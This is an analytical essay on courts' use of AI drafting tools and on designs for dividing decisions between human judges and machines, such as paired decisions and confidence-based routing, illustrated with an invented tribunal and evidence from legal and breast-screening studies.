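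The parties may never learn that a machine drafted a ruling in their case. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew about the tests. State rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI but not to disclose it, and the two courts' policies require disclosure only when AI wrote the entire document. The Los Angeles policy seems to require almost no disclosure, because judges also have a duty to edit the draft, and a ruling they have edited is no longer written entirely by AI.

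Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, accepts that AI could save judges time on repetitive civil motions. He objects to AI-drafted tentative rulings because the judge would see a proposed answer before reaching her own. A judge outside the pilot made the same complaint, saying that the draft becomes a reference point even for a judge who rejects it. This is the anchoring problem again, except that the anchor is several pages of argument instead of a number. The two criminal motions also alarm Hochman, because an error there could send the wrong person to prison or let a guilty one go.

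### Riverside, Michigan and the missing results

Riverside County, east of Los Angeles, has a $10,000 agreement for a more limited trial. Seven civil and probate attorneys can use Learned Hand for research memos, and the court says it isn't using the tool to draft tentative rulings. But the court's emails show how such a trial could grow. Klapper asked for a list of the motions "that generate the most pain", and for criminal cases the court suggested those with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences. Those records are long partly because so much is at stake, so a court that chooses tasks by how much reading they involve may start by automating the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

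The Michigan Supreme Court has used the software since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases. A faulty summary could do lasting harm, because a refusal usually ends the case.

None of these courts appears to have published results. The Los Angeles court says it evaluates the tool every quarter by the standards it applies to law clerks, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. Those standards measure the quality of the draft, not whether reading it changes or improves a judge's decisions.

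Clio, a legal technology company, bought Learned Hand in September 2026, as Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reports. A former chief justice of Michigan will lead Clio's business with courts, according to Legal Futures' *Clio recruits former Chief Justice Bridget Mary McCormack* (2026). Clio also sells research and drafting software to law firms, according to a press release from its partner Lexsoft Systems (2026). It could soon supply both the software that lawyers use to write a motion and the software that the court uses to draft its ruling on that motion.

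Machine drafts are still rare in the American federal courts. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 1.8% of surveyed judges said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, 2.7% to edit them, and another 4.5% to "inform decisions". Some judges may be reluctant to admit using AI, but even if the true figures were several times higher, only a small minority of judges would be using it in these ways.

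### Is a machine like a law clerk?

The Los Angeles court defends the pilot by pointing out that judges have long had clerks and research attorneys to summarise, research and draft for them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks American judges write every word they sign, but it doesn't answer Hochman's objection. In both cases, the judge receives a file that a clerk or a machine has already gone through to pick out what matters. Hochman himself says that a clerk's tentative view "greatly influences" the judge who reads it. If he is right, judges were anchored to other people's drafts long before courts used AI.

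Some judges won't accept drafts from humans either. For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups in 2025 with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. One judge said that nobody else would write any part of their judgments. An assistant might prepare a chronology, but the judge would still go to the individual documents. Another laughed at the idea of telling a machine to write a judgment in the judge's own style. The software in Los Angeles does something close to this, using samples of a judge's writing. A judge may find it harder to distrust a draft that sounds like her own work.

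Solovey and colleagues think drafting help may make more sense in lower courts, which have far more cases and less time to write. But lower courts also have to establish the facts, and a judge who mostly does fact-finding said it was "very much on the human side of the boundary". So a draft's version of the facts can do the most damage in the courts that most need help with drafting.

The most obvious difference between a clerk and a machine is scale. A clerk with a bad habit, such as skimming witness statements, affects one judge for a year or two, while software with the same habit affects every court that buys it. The company Learned Hand says that trial courts in ten states use its technology. A clerk's slowness also limits how many drafts a judge has to read, and software would remove that limit without making the judge read any faster. In Los Angeles, where each judicial officer gets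 an average of about 2,000 new cases a year, software could draft something in all of them.

Clerks also make different mistakes from one another. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) compared answers to legal questions and found that people disagreed much more than models did, even when the models came from different families. Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the three models tend to give the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement among three clerks would be.

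A supporter of codified justice would welcome this uniformity, since two cleaners with the same facts would get the same draft. But uniformity can also make a mistake harder to catch. If half the clerks in a state misread "four weeks of work", judges will issue conflicting rulings and an appeal court will eventually notice. Drafts that all contain the same misreading may not produce any conflicting rulings.

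A judge can usually ask a clerk what she left out of a draft, and the clerk may remember a page that bothered her. A model can answer too, but its answer may be a new guess rather than an account of how it produced the draft. The judge is formally responsible in both cases. However, Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court dismissed a lawsuit against a state judge accused of leaving a whole ruling to AI.

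Bad work by a machine may also be harder to recognise. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), experienced examiners marked machine answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They found that GPT-4.1 had written polished prose but invented a problem that wasn't in the case. One warned that such a ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Current models are much better, so these failures are weak evidence of how often a 2026 draft goes wrong. The warning still applies, because a judge gets less practice at finding errors as they become rarer, and the prose around them gives her no reason to slow down.

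Klapper's best reply is that a court can test software for bias in ways it can't test a clerk. He is right, although Learned Hand had not published the results of its own tests by May 2026.

### What happened when people had help

The closest experiment to a court's review of drafts concerns debt collection lawsuits. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a contest. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in the Los Angeles court, so there is rarely anyone to point out mistakes. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages.

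*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have had to correct first. At these error rates, a machine would not need to be very accurate to improve on a four-minute human review.

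They then built an assistant that reports on each requirement separately and highlights the supporting passage in the original file. In a randomised trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without it. Averaged across requirements, students who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where students had to search through many documents, and there they made up to 62% fewer errors. Worledge and colleagues also changed the defendants' names to suggest different races and genders, much as Klapper recommends, and found no meaningful difference in the assistant's accuracy.

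The students had more time than the court's attorneys, which may have made the gain from AI look smaller than it would be in practice. But students may also welcome help that an experienced attorney doesn't need, which could have made the gain look larger. The students were marked against the majority answers of three trained assistants, two of whom disagreed about one time in ten on the hardest requirements. This makes the 6% figure less precise than it looks, but it shouldn't favour either group.

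The more important limit is that the students didn't get a draft. Worledge and colleagues avoided long explanations because earlier research found that free-form explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. A draft ruling is a very long free-form explanation. The success of their approach supports pointing a reviewer to the evidence, and may even be a reason not to give her finished reasons.

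Two older studies they cite fit this reading. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had 59 law students write legal documents and found that GPT-4 made them much faster without changing the quality much. Both studies used very dated models, so the summaries might do better today.

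In one large experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 sitting trial judges in Pakistan, about half the national total, to three groups. The first group received an assistant called JudgeGPT (which shares its name with the paper by Ferrari and colleagues) and training in how to use it. The second received the assistant and a general course on law and technology, and the third took only the general course. The judges then returned to their real cases.

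Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as judges with the general course. Individual records of completed cases weren't available, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts that happened to have more of the trained judges with districts that had fewer. A district with the median share resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and writing quality improved slightly by the study's measures.

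This is good evidence that a language model can help overworked judges get through more cases, but much weaker evidence about whether the judges decide those cases correctly. Many people who wrongly lose never appeal, and a well-written judgment can discourage them from appealing. The result may also not carry over to Los Angeles, because the Pakistani judges have no support staff, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, and an assistant is more useful to someone who has never had a clerk. The training also steered judges towards improving and summarising texts rather than generating whole ones.

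No published experiment seems to have given sitting judges a finished draft in some live cases and not in others, so nobody yet knows how often a draft changes who wins.

### Keeping the judge's own view

The invented tribunal can show what a remedy has to achieve. As before, the human and the machine share 300 errors, and where they disagree the machine is right 700 times and the human 500 times. Suppose a draft leads the judge to adopt the machine's answer in a share *p* of the disagreements, whether the answer is right or wrong. The tribunal's errors are then

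300 + 700(1 − *p*) + 500*p* = 1,000 − 200*p*.

If she follows 95% of the drafts, the total is 810. If she resists every draft, the total returns to 1,000, so independence alone gains nothing here. A remedy has to help her reject bad drafts more often than good ones.

As with a score, the court could make her first record a tentative view, in two lines that give the result and the main reason. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) reports that Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, recently suggested something similar for law firms. He proposed that lawyers write a first draft without AI, because those who never learn to write an argument may not learn to catch a bad one. Recording a view first takes more time with a draft than with a score, because the judge must read the papers that the draft was supposed to save her from reading. It also prompts a second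 look only when she and the machine disagree, so it would not catch the 300 errors they share.

Asking the software for two drafts, one for each outcome, could correct some of those. A draft in the cleaner's favour would have to address day 20, and page 31 would help it do that. If the opposing draft corrected a quarter of the 300, the tribunal would make 75 fewer errors. But the judge would also read a persuasive argument for the wrong side in the 8,500 claims that she and the machine both get right. If it misled her in 1% of them, she would make 85 new errors. Two drafts probably suit close cases better than routine ones, and the court should check that the software doesn't write a noticeably weaker draft for the side it would have rejected.

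An issues memo gives the judge the questions, the arguments and the places in the file where the evidence is, but no conclusion. Riverside's research memos may be close to this if they don't recommend a result. The judge still has to write the reasons, and several of the British judges thought that writing was part of deciding. The danger is that the way the memo frames a question may influence the decision. A judge given the question "Was the claimant at work on day 20?" may simply answer it, without considering the more arguable question of whether two hours at work break the four weeks. A memo also saves less time than a draft, and a court with a long backlog may not be willing to accept that.

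Sending the parties the machine's draft, labelled as such and early enough for them to correct it, would be more useful than telling them only that the judge used AI. A bare notice gives them little to respond to and may encourage losers to complain about the software instead of the ruling. Courts that already issue tentative rulings could send the draft with little extra work. The judge should still write down her own view before reading the draft, because the parties' objections will come too late to show her what she would have thought without it.

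Disclosure can't help a debtor who never answers the lawsuit. In those cases, the requirement-by-requirement report with citations that Worledge and colleagues tested looks like a better choice than a draft. Nobody is in court to object, so only the person reading the file can catch a mistake, and she is more likely to catch it if the report points her to the evidence.

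## Having a human and a machine decide the same case independently

A judge who reads a machine's draft before making up her mind can't say afterwards what she would have decided without it. A paired decision avoids this, because she and the machine each record an answer before seeing the other's. If the answers match, the decision stands, and if they differ, a rule the tribunal fixed in advance settles the claim.

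Suppose the judge sees the cleaner's shift on day 20 and refuses to pay her, while the machine finds page 31 and would pay. If either had seen the other's answer first, they might have adopted it, and nobody would have known the case was open to dispute. Because they decide independently, their disagreement is visible. The tribunal can enforce the separation with software that hides the machine's answer until the judge has entered hers.

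### Who wins a disagreement

The simplest rule is that the human's decision prevails when the two disagree. The machine then changes no outcomes, and the tribunal is paying only for a list of disagreements, which an auditor might find useful. If the judge may reconsider after seeing the list, the machine's decision becomes an advisory score that the judge sees only after making a first decision.

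A second human can decide instead. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied this rule in *The hybrid confirmation tree* and like it partly because at least one human has approved every final decision.

A criminal court might prefer whichever decision is milder for the accused. If the only choices are jail and release, this is the same as requiring the judge and the machine to agree on jail before someone is jailed. With more choices, the two rules can give different results. If the judge would give three years in prison and the machine one, the milder-outcome rule makes the sentence one year, but the agreement rule doesn't settle the length because they agree only on prison. The rules can also differ in what happens after a split. A court that requires agreement could treat the split like a hung jury and let the prosecutor try again, whereas under the milder-outcome rule the defendant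 has won.

To compare the rules, suppose again that 6,200 of the invented tribunal's 10,000 claimants qualify, and that the machine wrongly refuses 500 of them and wrongly pays 300 of the others. Suppose also that the human gets 10% of each group wrong. In every column of the table except the last, human and machine errors are independent, meaning they coincide only by chance. In the last column, the two share 400 errors, 250 of them wrongful refusals.

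| Rule for disagreements | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total errors | Total if 400 errors are shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human prevails | 620 | 380 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second human decides | 152 | 92 | 244 | 500 |
| Milder outcome prevails (either can pay) | 50 | 650 | 700 | 780 |
| Both must agree to pay | 1,070 | 30 | 1,100 | 1,020 |

The milder-outcome rule nearly eliminates wrongful refusals but allows more wrongful payments. At a bail hearing, it would jail fewer people who would have behaved and release more who go on to miss court or commit an offence. The last rule does the reverse, and makes more mistakes than the human would alone. Requiring both to agree protects a person only when the agreement is needed to do something to her, and it works against her when she needs the agreement to get her money.

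The milder-outcome rule produces the same errors, 50 and 650, as letting the machine grant claims and only a human refuse them. In both arrangements, the claimant is paid if either the human or the machine would grant her claim. But the milder-outcome rule needs 10,000 human decisions instead of 4,000. The extra 6,000 keep the judge from knowing what the machine decided. A tribunal could get much of this benefit with fewer extra decisions by mixing some claims the machine approved in with the ones it sends to the judge.

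Many machines produce a probability, so someone has to choose the cutoff above which it counts as a yes, and that choice changes the effect of the second-human rule. Berger and colleagues point out that if a bail court sets the cutoff so high that the machine never outputs "detain", nobody goes to jail unless two humans agree. If the court sets it so low that the machine always outputs "detain", nobody goes home unless two humans agree. Between these extremes, raising the cutoff reduces wrongful detentions but increases wrongful releases, even though the written rule stays the same. Choosing the cutoff is therefore partly a choice about how many people to jail unnecessarily, so the court should set it in its published rules rather than leave it to a supplier.

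### When both make the same mistake

The second-human rule looks by far the best in the table, but its result depends heavily on how often the human and the machine are both wrong about the same case.

If their errors are independent, the human also gets 10% of the machine's 800 wrong claims wrong, so both are wrong on 80. Only the human is wrong on 920 claims and only the machine on 720, so they disagree on 1,640. The second human gets 10% of these wrong, or 164, which brings the total to 244 errors.

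If the human and the machine are both wrong in 400 claims, they disagree in only 1,000. The second human gets 100 of those 1,000 wrong. She never sees the 400 because the first human and the machine agreed on them, so the total is 500 wrong decisions.

A human judge and a machine are more likely to make the same mistakes than unrelated ones. A language model has learned law from the same kind of judgments and textbooks as judges have, and a model trained on the tribunal's own rulings will pick up its judges' habits. Both also rely on the same file. If a scanner turned the cleaner's "2 hours" into "12 hours", a careful judge and a perfect machine would both refuse her.

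Hard cases alone would cause the problem, even if neither of these things were true. Suppose 2,000 of the claims are hard, and the human gets 40% of them wrong and the machine 32%. On the 8,000 easy claims, the human gets 2.5% wrong and the machine 2%. The human still makes 1,000 errors in total and the machine 800, and their errors are independent within each group of claims. Yet they now share 260 errors instead of 80, because both tend to go wrong on the hard claims.

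Most of the disagreements are also hard claims, so the second human gets a much harder set of claims than the first. If she has the same error rates as the first human on easy and hard claims, she gets about 380 of her 1,280 claims wrong, or 30% instead of 10%. The tribunal then makes 640 errors, which is fewer than either adjudicator makes alone but far more than the 244 it would make if all claims were equally hard.

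Evidence from outside the courts also suggests that humans and machines tend to make the same mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared three-person committees with AI models on questions about the safety of AI systems. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and one of the models 65.3%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where 0 means they overlap only by chance and 1 means they fall on exactly the same questions. In the invented tribunal, 400 shared errors would give a correlation of about 0.39. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the safety questions were much harder than a routine claim, but the result suggests that 400 is more realistic than 80. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.60, so two machines would catch fewer of each other's mistakes than a human and a machine would.

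How much human and AI errors overlap varies by task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found relatively few cases in which a human could correct the AI, but on one dataset the errors hardly overlapped. A tribunal would have to measure the overlap on its own cases.

Telling the machine to think differently from the human probably won't eliminate the overlap in their errors either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tried this with forecasts, where human and model errors were also positively correlated. The prompts told the model to predict and correct human errors, to argue against the human's reasons or its own, or to rely on different information. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

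People who forget about shared errors will trust an agreed decision too much. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect, which means treating agreement between two sources as independent confirmation when they are partly drawing on the same evidence. About 1% of the tribunal's agreed decisions would be wrong if the errors were independent, but 4.4% would be wrong with 400 shared errors. An appeal judge who hears that a human and a machine separately reached the same answer may give the cleaner's appeal less attention than it deserves.

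### A second human may side with the first

Berger and colleagues tested the second-human rule on six existing sets of human and machine answers, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and whether a defendant would be arrested again. They applied the rule to answers that people had already given separately, so nobody was actually asked to break a tie, and the second human never knew there was a disagreement.

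In the rearrest data, which covered 1,000 defendants, the rule was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among three humans, and it used 44% fewer human decisions. It beat the majority vote in the other five datasets too. But in all six, the machine alone was more accurate than the machine with two humans.

A court that pairs a human with a machine for accuracy may find that a second human overrules the machine too often when the machine is the better of the two. In five of the six sets, humans' answers were more closely tied to other humans' answers than to the machine's, so the second human tends to make the same mistakes as the first. The exception was rearrest, where the difference was very small and went the other way.

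In the tribunal's 1,000 disagreements, the machine is right 600 times and the first human 400 times. If the second human sides with the first 70% of the time, whoever is right, she gets 540 of these claims wrong. The 400 errors that the first human and the machine share bring the total to 940. Settling the disagreements by coin toss would have given 900 errors, and following the machine would have given 800. The second human has to get at least 60% of the disputed claims right for the arrangement to match the machine alone.

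A court might still want the arrangement. Berger and colleagues defend it mainly as a way to keep a human answerable for every decision at a lower cost than a human panel, and it can do that without outperforming the machine.

### Evidence from breast screening

Researchers have tried something similar on a large scale in breast cancer screening. In many countries, two specialists read every screening mammogram, and if they disagree about whether to call the woman back for more tests, a further reading settles it. This let researchers replace one reader with a machine and compare the results.

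The largest body of randomised evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, including cancers found between screening rounds after a scan that looked normal. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

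MASAI did not test a paired decision, though. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists to look at. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. This design combined an advisory score with extra human attention for the riskier cases. The trial is good evidence that a well-designed combination of human and AI can beat two humans, but it provides little evidence about having the human and the AI decide independently.

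Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took old scans from two London screening centres, kept the first human reader's decision, and replaced the second reader's with an AI tool's. As in the clinics, pairs of specialists then settled disagreements, and at one centre they also reviewed scans that both readers had flagged. The study covered 45,602 women after exclusions, with more than three years of follow-up.

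The results were about as good as with two humans, but disagreements rose sharply. At the centre that settled only disagreements, the share of scans needing a further decision rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40% if settling a disagreement takes five times as long as reading a scan.

It is more worrying that the specialists who settled disagreements mostly dismissed signs of cancer that the AI had detected and that humans tend to miss, even though they were looking at the same scans. Before the specialists ruled, a human and the AI had together flagged 32.4% of the cancers that would later appear between screenings, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. Afterward, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%.

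The human reviewers had reason to doubt the AI. They correctly dismissed 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. Across the whole study they wrongly dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged, but in 36 of the 84 whose location was on record, the AI had marked the wrong place. In those 36 cases, the AI was right to call the woman back, but for the wrong reason. A judge settling a dispute would face the same difficulty with a machine that reached the right result by a bad argument.

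The specialists could see which opinion came from the AI, and this may have affected their decisions. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed radiologists a first opinion from either an AI or another radiologist, and told them the source only half the time. Telling them the source raised the share of first-reader errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. After adjusting for how often the first opinion was right, they were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a radiologist. But they also rejected 13 correct findings by the AI and, on the study's own counts, none by a radiologist.

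A tribunal could avoid that choice by giving the second judge the file without either answer and counting her decision as a vote. She couldn't learn from the machine's reasons, but she would be less likely to dismiss page 31 just because a machine had found it.

### What carries over to courts

The increase in disputes probably carries over, as does the tendency of the person who settles them to undo the machine's contribution, but the measured gains in accuracy are less likely to.

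The main obstacle is that no later event will show whether the cleaner deserved her money. The Swedish researchers knew their arrangement worked because they waited two years and counted the cancers that had appeared. The tribunal can use its careful panel's decisions as a substitute, but a second panel would answer 300 of the 10,000 claims differently, which is more than the 244 errors in the most optimistic calculation. At that error rate, the tribunal could no longer tell a mistake from a reasonable difference of opinion.

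Readers of a mammogram also look at the same picture, while a judge can question the cleaner and learn about the two hours. If the machine has only the file, it and the judge will disagree partly because they have different evidence. That should make their errors less alike, which helps catch them. But the second judge needs to hold a hearing too, or she'll be settling the disagreement with less information than the first judge had.

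A reader only has to say yes or no, while a court also gives reasons. Suppose the judge doesn't believe the doctor's letter and refuses the cleaner, and the machine refuses her because of day 20. The refusal stands because they agree on the result, even though the judge would have forgiven the two hours and the machine accepted the letter. They had no reason for refusing her in common. A tribunal should compare the reasons before it lets an agreed refusal stand.

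Screening programmes have also tested a rule that courts could borrow, which treats the two possible outcomes differently. In one version described in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, the AI replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first that a woman doesn't need to come back. Under a similar rule, the tribunal could pay a claim if one human and the machine agreed to it, but would always need two humans to refuse one. This would add more than 3,000 human decisions a year.

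The savings from pairing also largely disappear in court. Pairing saved work in screening because every scan already had two readers. Most trial courts use one judge, who would still hear every case if paired with a machine. The invented tribunal now needs 10,000 human decisions. With pairing, it would need 11,000 if the human and machine shared 400 errors, or 11,640 if their errors were independent. When the machine ruled first and a human heard appeals, the tribunal needed 620 hearings and was left with 702 errors. With 400 shared errors, pairing would reduce that total to 500 but require over 10,000 more hearings, or about 51 for each error prevented. With independent errors, it would reduce the total to 244, with about 24 more hearings for each error prevented. Pairing doesn't depend on wronged people knowing how to appeal, which may be very valuable where someone could go to prison,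 but the extra hearings seem excessive for sick pay cases.

Pairing makes more financial sense where several humans already decide together. If the tribunal used two judges on every claim and a third to break ties, it would need 21,800 human decisions and would get 280 claims wrong, assuming the judges' errors were independent. Replacing one of the first two judges with the machine would nearly halve the number of human decisions.

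### Courts that come close

No court or tribunal appears to have used a paired decision, in which a machine decides the case blind and a fixed rule settles disagreements. Several have arrangements that slightly resemble it.

Some Chinese courts were testing an "abnormal judgment warning", according to The Diplomat (2019). The software compares a judge's ruling with rulings in similar cases and issues a warning if it differs significantly. Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* describes a platform in Yibin, Sichuan, that flags certain kinds of case to a higher court, where a human decides whether to intervene. Kazakhstan has used a system since December 2023 that compares rulings, identifies anomalies and predicts the outcome of civil cases, according to a Kazakh account on the website of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court.

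In the Chinese systems, a judge who departs from the pattern of earlier cases may attract a superior's attention, and she knows this while she is deciding. She can guess the machine's answer from those cases, so she isn't effectively blind to it. University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) reports that the alerts discourage nuanced reasoning, and that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. This is one critical account with no error counts, but the effect is what one would expect, because judges who get into trouble only for disagreeing will learn to agree, which makes the second opinion worthless.

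The Dane County bail trial came closest to blind pairing in a court, though by accident. When the Commissioner had no printout, he decided without seeing the formula's scores, although he may have been able to guess them to some extent. In the first-year figures from Ben-Michael and colleagues, his decision differed from the formula's recommendation in 30% of those cases. If a second judge had reheard every such case, an afternoon with 40 defendants would have led to about 12 rehearings.

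The court could have required the Commissioner and the formula to agree before it demanded cash bail, without adding a second judge. The Commissioner imposed cash bail in about 25% of these cases, and he and the formula agreed on it in about 16%, so the rule would have spared roughly one defendant in eleven from cash bail. If bail changes the behaviour of as few people as the county's later results suggest, the rule would probably have caused only a small increase in missed court dates and new arrests.

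## Sending each case to human or machine by the machine's confidence

Confidence routing sends a claim to a human judge only when the machine's confidence is low. Pairing a judge with a machine, by contrast, requires a human decision on every claim, including thousands that the machine would almost never get wrong. For each claim, the machine produces an answer and a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. If the number is above a threshold, the answer becomes the decision; otherwise, a human decides the claim alone. This is a form of separation because each claim has a single decider, but routing divides the work claim by claim, so two claims of the same kind can go to different deciders.

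### Setting the threshold

On a yes-or-no question, the machine's confidence runs from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. The machine is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated machine gets about 900 right out of 1,000 claims that it answers with 90% confidence.

Besides being calibrated, the machine's confidence has to be higher on the claims it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. In the invented tribunal, 62% of claimants qualify for the payment. A machine that approved every claim with 62% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for every claim, so the tribunal couldn't use it to decide which ones to send to a human.

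Suppose the tribunal sets the threshold at 95%, and the claims divide as follows. (As before, all the tribunal's figures are invented.)

| Machine's confidence | Claims | Errors if the machine decides | Errors if the human decides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% or more | 6,000 | 180 | 540 |
| Below 95% | 4,000 | 620 | 460 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

The machine decides the 6,000 claims it is confident about, and the human hears the other 4,000. Together they make 180 + 460 = 640 errors, fewer than either would make alone. Claims that are hard for a machine tend to be hard for people too, so the human's error rate is higher on the claims she receives than on the rest. But it rises only from 9% to 11.5%, while the machine's rises from 3% to 15.5%.

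A tribunal that cares only about accuracy should pass a claim to the human when she is more likely than the machine to get it right, so the best threshold depends on both of them and need not be 95%. Suppose the machine's confidence is between 85% and 95% on 1,500 of the 4,000 claims, and that the human and the machine would each get 150 of those wrong. Lowering the threshold to 85% would reduce the number of hearings from 4,000 to 2,500 and still leave 640 errors. The other 1,500 hearings don't improve accuracy, though some claimants may be glad of them.

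Routing also takes a fairly large number of hearings to correct a machine. At the 95% threshold, it prevents 160 of the machine's 800 errors and uses 25 hearings for each error prevented. The appeal system prevented 98 errors with 620 hearings, or about six for each. Appeals take fewer hearings because the claimants choose which decisions to challenge. A tribunal could route claims first and still allow appeals from the machine's decisions.

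### When the confidence is wrong

In the next table, the human and the machine perform as well as before, and only the machine's confidence changes. The table assumes that the claims on the wrong side of the threshold are typical of the group they came from.

| Fault in the machine's confidence | Errors | Human hearings |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 640 | 4,000 |
| Too high: 2,000 of the unsure claims pass the threshold | 720 | 2,000 |
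| Too low: 3,000 of the confident claims fall below it | 820 | 7,000 |
| Unrelated to accuracy: the machine keeps 6,000 claims at random | 880 | 4,000 |

In the last two rows, the tribunal makes more errors than it would if the machine decided every claim. Because the machine's confidence is too low, human judges hear claims that the machine would decide better, although holding 7,000 hearings may look cautious.

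A tribunal can often correct confidence that is too high or too low. It takes a sample of claims with known answers, groups them by the machine's confidence, and replaces the confidence in each group with the share of those claims the machine got right. This works only if the machine is right more often when it is more confident, so it can't fix the confidence of the machine in the last row. It also requires known answers, so the tribunal has to pay its careful panel to decide the sample.

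An average can also hide lower accuracy on some kinds of cases. The machine might be right on 97% of the claims it decides confidently, but on only 85% of those with handwritten letters in the file. A new appeal ruling can make the calibration wrong overnight. If a court decides that two hours at work don't break the four weeks, a machine that learned from older rulings may keep refusing people like the cleaner with 97% confidence.

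Her claim shows a deeper limit of routing, which is that it can miss an error when the file lacks the page that would have made the machine unsure. If the machine reads page 31, where she says she went home ill, it should be unsure whether two hours count, and a human will decide. If the scanner skipped that page, the file shows an ordinary shift on day 20, and the machine refuses her claim with high confidence, without sending it to a human.

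### One curve instead of endless experiments

A tribunal that routes claims still has to decide what to tell the human judge about the claims she gets. It could show her the machine's forecast, hide it, or reduce it to "likely", "unlikely" or "uncertain". There are too many combinations of routing and disclosure to test them all. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found a way to compare them by measuring a single curve.

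Suppose people are checking whether statements are true, and a calibrated machine gives a statement probability *x* of being true. The curve *V*(*x*) is the share of such statements that people classify correctly when they can see *x*. Someone who ignored her own opinion and followed the machine would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The routing rule is to automate the cases where this probability is higher than *V*(*x*) and leave the rest to people.

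In the data, people who saw a forecast of 50% were right about 62% of the time, whereas following the machine would have been right only half the time, so these statements should go to people. At a forecast of 81%, people were right only about 79% of the time, so following the machine alone would have been slightly better.

The curve also shows that blurring the machine's forecasts would make people less accurate. People got about 73% right at a forecast of 24% and 79% right at 81%, an average of 76%. If the machine merged such cases and reported a forecast in the middle, people would do much worse, since they got only about 64% right at a forecast of 57%. When the curve is convex, meaning that it sags in the middle like this one, it is best to show people the exact forecast. But if a confident forecast makes people stop checking, a vaguer one may give better results.

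All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on its wording or on which statements the machine has already removed. That isn't quite true, because statements on which the machine was confident were also slightly easier for people, as they are in the invented tribunal. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used the curve to predict how several designs would perform and tested the predictions on new people. Every prediction was within about two percentage points of the result.

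### The fact-checking experiment

The machine was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, used without internet access. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and about two-thirds were true. The researchers scored each statement by the probability the model gave to answering "true" rather than "false". They then sorted the statements into 200 groups by score and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its group.

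In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each checked 30 statements while seeing the forecast. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for every correct answer, and were told after each answer whether the statement was true. In the second stage, new participants worked under five designs in random order. The table shows four of these designs, with the machine alone for comparison.

| Design | Type | Correct |
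|---|---|---:|
| People without a forecast | Human alone | 68.9% |
| People see the forecast on every statement | Blending | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o decides everything | Machine alone | 73.3% |
| Machine decides when confident, people decide the rest without a forecast | Separation | 74.7% |
| Machine decides when confident, people decide the rest with a forecast | Both | 74.9% |

This comparison of blending with separation is unusually direct because both used the same people and the same machine. Separation was 2.4 points more accurate and took about 64% less human time per statement. Adding the forecast to the statements that people still decided raised accuracy by another 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

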